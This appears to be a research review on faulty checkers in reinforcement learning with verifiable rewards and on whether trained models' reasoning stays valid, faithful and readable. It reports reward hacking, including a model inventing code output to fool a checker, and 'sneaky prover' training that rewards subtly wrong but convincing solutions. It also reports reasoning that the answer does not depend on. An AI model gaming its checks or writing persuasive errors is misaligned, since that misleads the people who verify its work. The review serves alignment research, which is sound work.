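### When the checker accepts wrong work

Wrongly accepted answers can be more dangerous than wrongly rejected ones, because training teaches the model to produce more of them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added deliberate errors to an accurate checker for decimal arithmetic. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the model switched to another format, so learning was only delayed.

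Accepting answers that were merely close to the right number made accuracy level off too early. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so improving earned the model little extra reward. This was an extreme form of partial credit, since near misses earned the same full marks as right answers. Scoring them lower would have kept rewarding the model for getting the number exactly right.

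The checker also accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it and kept doing arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the accurate checker. The overall error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes, and even a checker that rarely made mistakes at first could cause a collapse.

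Errors in real test suites may be less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set of about 105. Zhang found that about 48% of the 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set were wrong. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks.

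The two experiments differ in how easily a model can exploit the error. Writing "python" worked on every question, but a wrong program that passed one task's weak tests usually wouldn't help with another task. Zhang found no increase in the share of wrongly rewarded programs over 400 training steps. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn a trick that works across tasks.

A strict order makes an accepted error especially hard to correct, because a judge that detects the flaw can lower the response's rank only within the top tier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without losing right answers. They propose auditing some responses with a more reliable source and using the results to correct the updates. This makes accepted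 errors less likely and right answers more likely, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward the checker still gives those errors.

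## Does explanation suffer when only the answer counts?

A checker that grades only final answers doesn't assess the explanation, even if it never mislabels an answer. An explanation can be good or bad in four separate ways. Its steps can be valid, meaning each is true and follows from the ones before. It can reflect how the model reached its answer. It can be clear enough for a reader to spot a mistake. And it can teach the reader to solve similar problems alone.

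Explanations often have some of these properties but not others. A list of all 24 divisors of 360 is valid and easy to check, but it won't help anyone count the divisors of a much larger number. If a model produces a memorized answer and then writes out 4 × 3 × 2, readers can learn the method from the explanation, but it doesn't reflect how the model got 24. Reasoning that switches between English and Chinese can be valid, and the answer can depend on it, but few readers can follow it.

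Rewarding only the final answer can still affect the reasoning, because the model writes its reasoning first and the answer depends on it. Training makes valid steps more likely if they lead to right answers more often, and it makes the model more likely to write out its steps if it needs them to get the answer. The reward doesn't protect readability or how well the reasoning teaches in the same way, because no reader takes part in the training.

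### When right answers favour valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn the point about validity into a theorem. Let *p* be the share of responses with valid reasoning. Valid reasoning ends in a right answer with probability α, and invalid reasoning with probability β. In a large group of responses, the average group-relative advantages approach

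Valid reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ

Invalid reasoning: −*p*(α − β) / σ

where σ is the spread of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training favours valid reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

Suppose 30% of responses reason validly, and that valid reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α) and invalid reasoning 20% of the time (β). Valid responses then have an average advantage of about +1.00 and invalid ones about −0.43. But 34% of the right answers come from invalid reasoning, and each of them gets the same +1.20 as a right answer reached validly. The pressure towards validity comes entirely from invalid responses that end in wrong answers.

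The theorem therefore matters less where bad reasoning often succeeds, and if α and β are nearly equal, the pressure towards valid reasoning almost disappears. A particular shortcut can also be an exception to the average. If guessing a pattern from small cases, for instance, gave the right answer 95% of the time in this example, its average advantage would be +1.10, and training would favour it over valid reasoning.

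Wen, Liu and colleagues also tested the idea on DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Earlier studies had found that untrained models catch up with trained ones if each gets many tries at a problem and only needs to succeed once. Some researchers concluded that training only helps a model find solutions it could already reach more quickly. Lucky guesses could also explain the result. If a competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

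They therefore counted a success only if a second language model also judged the reasoning valid. By that measure, the trained model beat its starting model at every number of tries up to 1,024. The judge was a small model, but the researchers checked its reliability by hand. This is good evidence that answer rewards can make valid reasoning more common in mathematics, where flawed reasoning usually leads to wrong answers on hard problems.

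### When the model doesn't need its written reasoning

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. They measured its reasoning in two ways.

The first measure, causal importance, is whether the answer depends on the written steps. The researchers cut the reasoning short at each point, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the probability barely changes, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started to explain. The second measure, sufficiency, is whether another model can use the reasoning. The researchers removed the stated answer from the text, then had a verifier model answer once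 from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning plus the question. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers agree.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. When the task was to transform a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

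Yu and colleagues retrained the model to answer immediately, to test whether it needed the reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model that wrote out its reasoning was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. So answer rewards seem to keep the reasoning connected to the answer only when the model needs that reasoning.

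On eight tasks where sufficiency and causal importance had been close to zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, which they had asked to explain as if teaching a student. Reasoning and accuracy then improved together. With 64 examples, sufficiency after reinforcement learning rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4. The examples contained good strategies as well as clear writing, so the accuracy gain doesn't show that clarity itself made the model better at the puzzles.

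### Harder for people to check

The best evidence about human readers comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now old. The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only right answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

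The researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements across all the models they compared. People judged the starting model's solutions reliably. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, says the evaluators made nearly twice as many errors.

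Some of this loss may come from the time limit, because a long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds however well it reads. The researchers also paid people for completing judgements, accurate or not, which encourages shortcuts. More importantly for strict priority, the reward had no term for readability, so the experiment shows what can happen when only correctness is rewarded. A reward that put correctness first and readability second would at least have favoured the clearer of two correct solutions.

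*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar problem in a much larger model. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next version, the developers added a reward equal to

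(words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning)

The new reward made the reasoning more readable. It left mathematics results about the same and made coding results slightly worse. The developers added the reward terms together, so correctness didn't come strictly first. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with the right markers and consistent language scores 2, while a right answer with no markers and half its reasoning in the wrong language scores 1.5.

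The language reward made a bigger difference in *Think Natively* (2025), which trained a small model to reason in the user's own language. Without that reward, the model became more accurate but answered every question in English. Someone who ranked policies strictly by accuracy first would have to prefer the English-only model, even for users who can't read English. Unlike the decline in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, this problem comes from strict priority itself. Adding language as a second tier wouldn't prevent it, because that tier only matters when two models are equally accurate, and these aren't.

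Using one language doesn't guarantee that a reader can follow the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a grader score readability from 0 to 4. Reasoning in a different language from the prompt gets 0, but confused or mistaken reasoning can still score well if a person can follow it. Scoring readability separately from validity is useful because a reader often needs to follow bad reasoning to recognize its flaws.

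### Writing for a weaker reader

Kirchner and colleagues tried to restore readability with a prover–verifier game, which trains a strong model (the prover) to write for a weak one (the verifier) that stands in for a human reader. In most of the experiments, the verifier's training had used roughly a thousandth of the computation used for the prover's.

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Then the prover practises two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that do. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick shouldn't work twice. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting the helpful prover's right solutions and rejecting every wrong one.

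By the last round, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. The prover had also become more accurate, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". A verifier trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, and one as large as the prover left the solutions accurate but hard to read.

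They suspected that the legibility tax was partly avoidable, because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated the two jobs. They trained a solver only for correctness, then a "translator" that rewrites the solver's work for a weak verifier and earns reward only if it keeps the same final answer.

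| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and using it lowered accuracy by one test problem. The combined model's loss of accuracy may have looked worse than usual in this experiment because the model had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee found that the rewritten solutions were shorter and better structured, but they didn't test the solutions on people.

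Separating the solver from the translator also weakens the link between the explanation and how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer, so the translator can replace the solver's method with one that reads better. That may be fine for a student, but an auditor who wants to know why the solver gave its answer needs the original reasoning.

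### Rewards that score the reasoning too

A developer can also reward qualities of the reasoning directly. Yu and colleagues added their sufficiency score to the reward for the answer, with equal weight. Sufficiency and causal importance both improved, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. The model could have copied the question into its reasoning, which would help the verifier without explaining anything, so the researchers repeated the measurement after removing paraphrases of the question. The gains remained.

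A more ambitious reward leaves out the answer key altogether. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, score reasoning on three dimensions:

- Confidence is the probability the model gave to its own words.
- Relevance measures whether the reasoning fits the question and any supporting documents, and whether it leads to the answer.
- Coherence is a score for logic and fluency from a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

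Each model wrote 20 responses per prompt and was then trained to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.8 points on a mathematics benchmark and 7.1 on predicting what programs do. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs of one right and one wrong response.

But the comparison favours the new reward in two ways. Its pairs consisted of the best and worst responses, while the correctness method paired a right and a wrong response at random, so the new reward's pairs had a sharper contrast. The coherence judge was also far larger than the models being trained. When Wang and colleagues used the new reward's scores to choose among Llama's responses, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.6%, and the coherence scores alone gave almost exactly the same accuracy. The benefit may therefore come mostly from a strong judge that can often recognize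 a right answer. These tests measure answers, so they give only indirect evidence about explanations.

For factual questions, the difficulty is checking each sentence efficiently. CorVer, the method in *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), finds the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often they appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence loses 0.2 points if they never appear together and gains 0.1 if they do so at least 20 times. Rewards for a correct final answer and proper formatting apply to the whole response. The researchers checked a sample of 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were true, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

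CorVer ignores the relation between subject and object, so a sentence saying Einstein was born in Princeton would probably earn the bonus. It also penalizes true statements about obscure people. Even so, it had the highest accuracy in 17 of 20 comparisons with four other methods for training factual accuracy. One small model's reasoning also improved slightly, with the average number of supported facts per response rising from 1.29 to 1.44 while unsupported ones stayed at about 0.25. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of the sentence rewards from that of the answer reward.

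Legal writing has to meet standards beyond accuracy. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to define three rewards for Chinese legal answers. The style reward measures how closely the wording resembles real court documents. The element reward covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision. The chain reward covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning steps, and penalizes repetition. Training with each reward improved the quality it measures and worked better than training with rewards based on outcomes alone.

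In this framework, the decision is only a quarter of the Element score. An answer with the wrong decision but full marks for parties, facts and statutes gets 0.75, while one with the right decision and half marks for the rest gets 0.625. That weighting might be sensible for a lawyer who will check the conclusion anyway, but it would be a poor one for a tenant who only wants to know whether an eviction is legal. The Style reward also wouldn't help the tenant much, because text that resembles a court judgment can be hard for a layperson to follow.

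### Rewarding presentation without correctness

One medical study goes to the opposite extreme from a correctness-only reward. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on 2,000 medical prompts with a reward that has no correctness term. For a response of *n* words, the reward is

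min(*n*/50, 1) + (different words)/*n* + 0.3 if it contains a full stop, question mark or similar − 0.3 if it has fewer than 5 words

A response of 50 different words with a full stop earns the maximum, 2.3, whether it tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance or to go for a run.

On 100 new prompts, the average response grew from 34 to 63 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences. The researchers compared answers to five questions and found the new ones better organized, with clearer warning signs and no obvious loss of accuracy. They ran no medical benchmark, and they warn that the reward could favour long, varied and medically wrong explanations. Early rewards cluster at the minimum of 0.01, which only an empty response can score under the published formula, so part of the reported improvement in reward may reflect fewer empty responses.

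The study shows that training can easily change how an explanation looks. It provides no evidence that readers understood more, and nothing in the reward would have stopped the medical content from getting worse.

### Should clarity count in a wrong answer?

A gated reward, which counts clarity only when the answer is right, avoids rewarding well-presented errors. But it also doesn't reward a model for making its errors easy to find, and clarity may help a reader most when the answer is wrong.

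As an invented example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. With unclear explanations, a reader accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With clear explanations, the reader accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Each accepted right answer adds 1 point, and each accepted wrong answer subtracts 5.

| Explanations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Value to the reader |
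|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 64 | 12 | 4 |
| Clear only when the answer is right | 76 | 12 | 16 |
| Always clear | 76 | 4 | 56 |

Clarity in the right answers adds 12 points, and clarity in the wrong ones adds 40. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is less than 1.5 points, clarity in the right answers is worth more.

Wrong answers can still be clear under a gate. The model usually can't be sure which of its answers are wrong, so a clear style learned from right answers should carry over to some extent. But the pressure towards clarity is proportional to the chance of being right. It is nine times as strong on a problem the model solves 90% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time, and zero on a problem it never solves. Most wrong answers come from the problems where the pressure is weakest. An unreliable checker makes this worse, because an obscure error may get past it and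 earn the full reward.

The obvious remedy is to pay for clarity in wrong answers as well. The danger is that "clarity" in practice often means how convincing a judge finds the text, and a reward for convincing wrong answers is exactly what trains the sneaky prover. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were sound except for a single subtle flaw, such as a wrong translation of the problem into an equation, and people caught fewer of them. (That finding comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected it.)

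Kirchner and colleagues compared a gated reward with one that penalizes convincing errors. The table shows what a helpful prover earns under each scheme. Convincingness is the verifier's score relative to the average for that problem, and the gated column gives the rewards when this average is 0.

| Solution | Convincingness | Gated reward | Penalty for convincing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
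| Right, slightly convincing | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, very convincing | +1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, slightly convincing | +0.2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |

The gated reward puts correctness first. The other reward, which ranks a slightly convincing wrong solution above an unconvincing right one, worked better in training. With the gate, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The researchers think this is because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. They may not have tuned the gated version well, and they didn't test it on human readers, so the result is weak evidence against gates in general.

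Even the penalty doesn't reward errors that are easy to find. A wrong solution scores best when it is slightly more convincing than average, and an obviously wrong one gets −1. Kim and Lee's translator has the same problem in a stronger form. When the solver is wrong, a write-up that is more convincing than the group's average gets a negative reward equal to its distance above that average in standard deviations, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four. Any write-up below the average gets −2, so the most convincing version of a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than an unconvincing one.

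A better target is whether the explanation leads the reader to the right verdict. Let *v* be the probability that a verifier gives to the answer being right after reading the whole response. A developer could then adapt RLCR, the reward for honest confidence, by putting *v* in place of the model's stated confidence:

R = *c* − (*v* − *c*)²

A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the verifier assigns it a 90% chance of being right, and 0 if the verifier assigns it no chance. This penalty for persuasive errors answers the main objection to scoring wrong answers. Right answers still score at least as high as wrong ones. If the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, the explanation with the highest expected reward is one that leads the verifier to assign it 30%, for the same reason that RLCR favours honest confidence.

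The model could satisfy this reward by admitting doubt without showing which step is weak, which would warn readers but not help them correct the mistake. It could also learn tricks that work only on the verifier, so the developer would need to keep retraining the verifier on new persuasive errors, as in the prover–verifier game. And the reward would help people only if they judge explanations roughly as the verifier does. Kirchner and colleagues found some such agreement in grade-school mathematics. A test on harder material would have to measure how often people catch the model's errors. Readability scores like those in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* wouldn't be enough, because that method grades only responses that solve the task.
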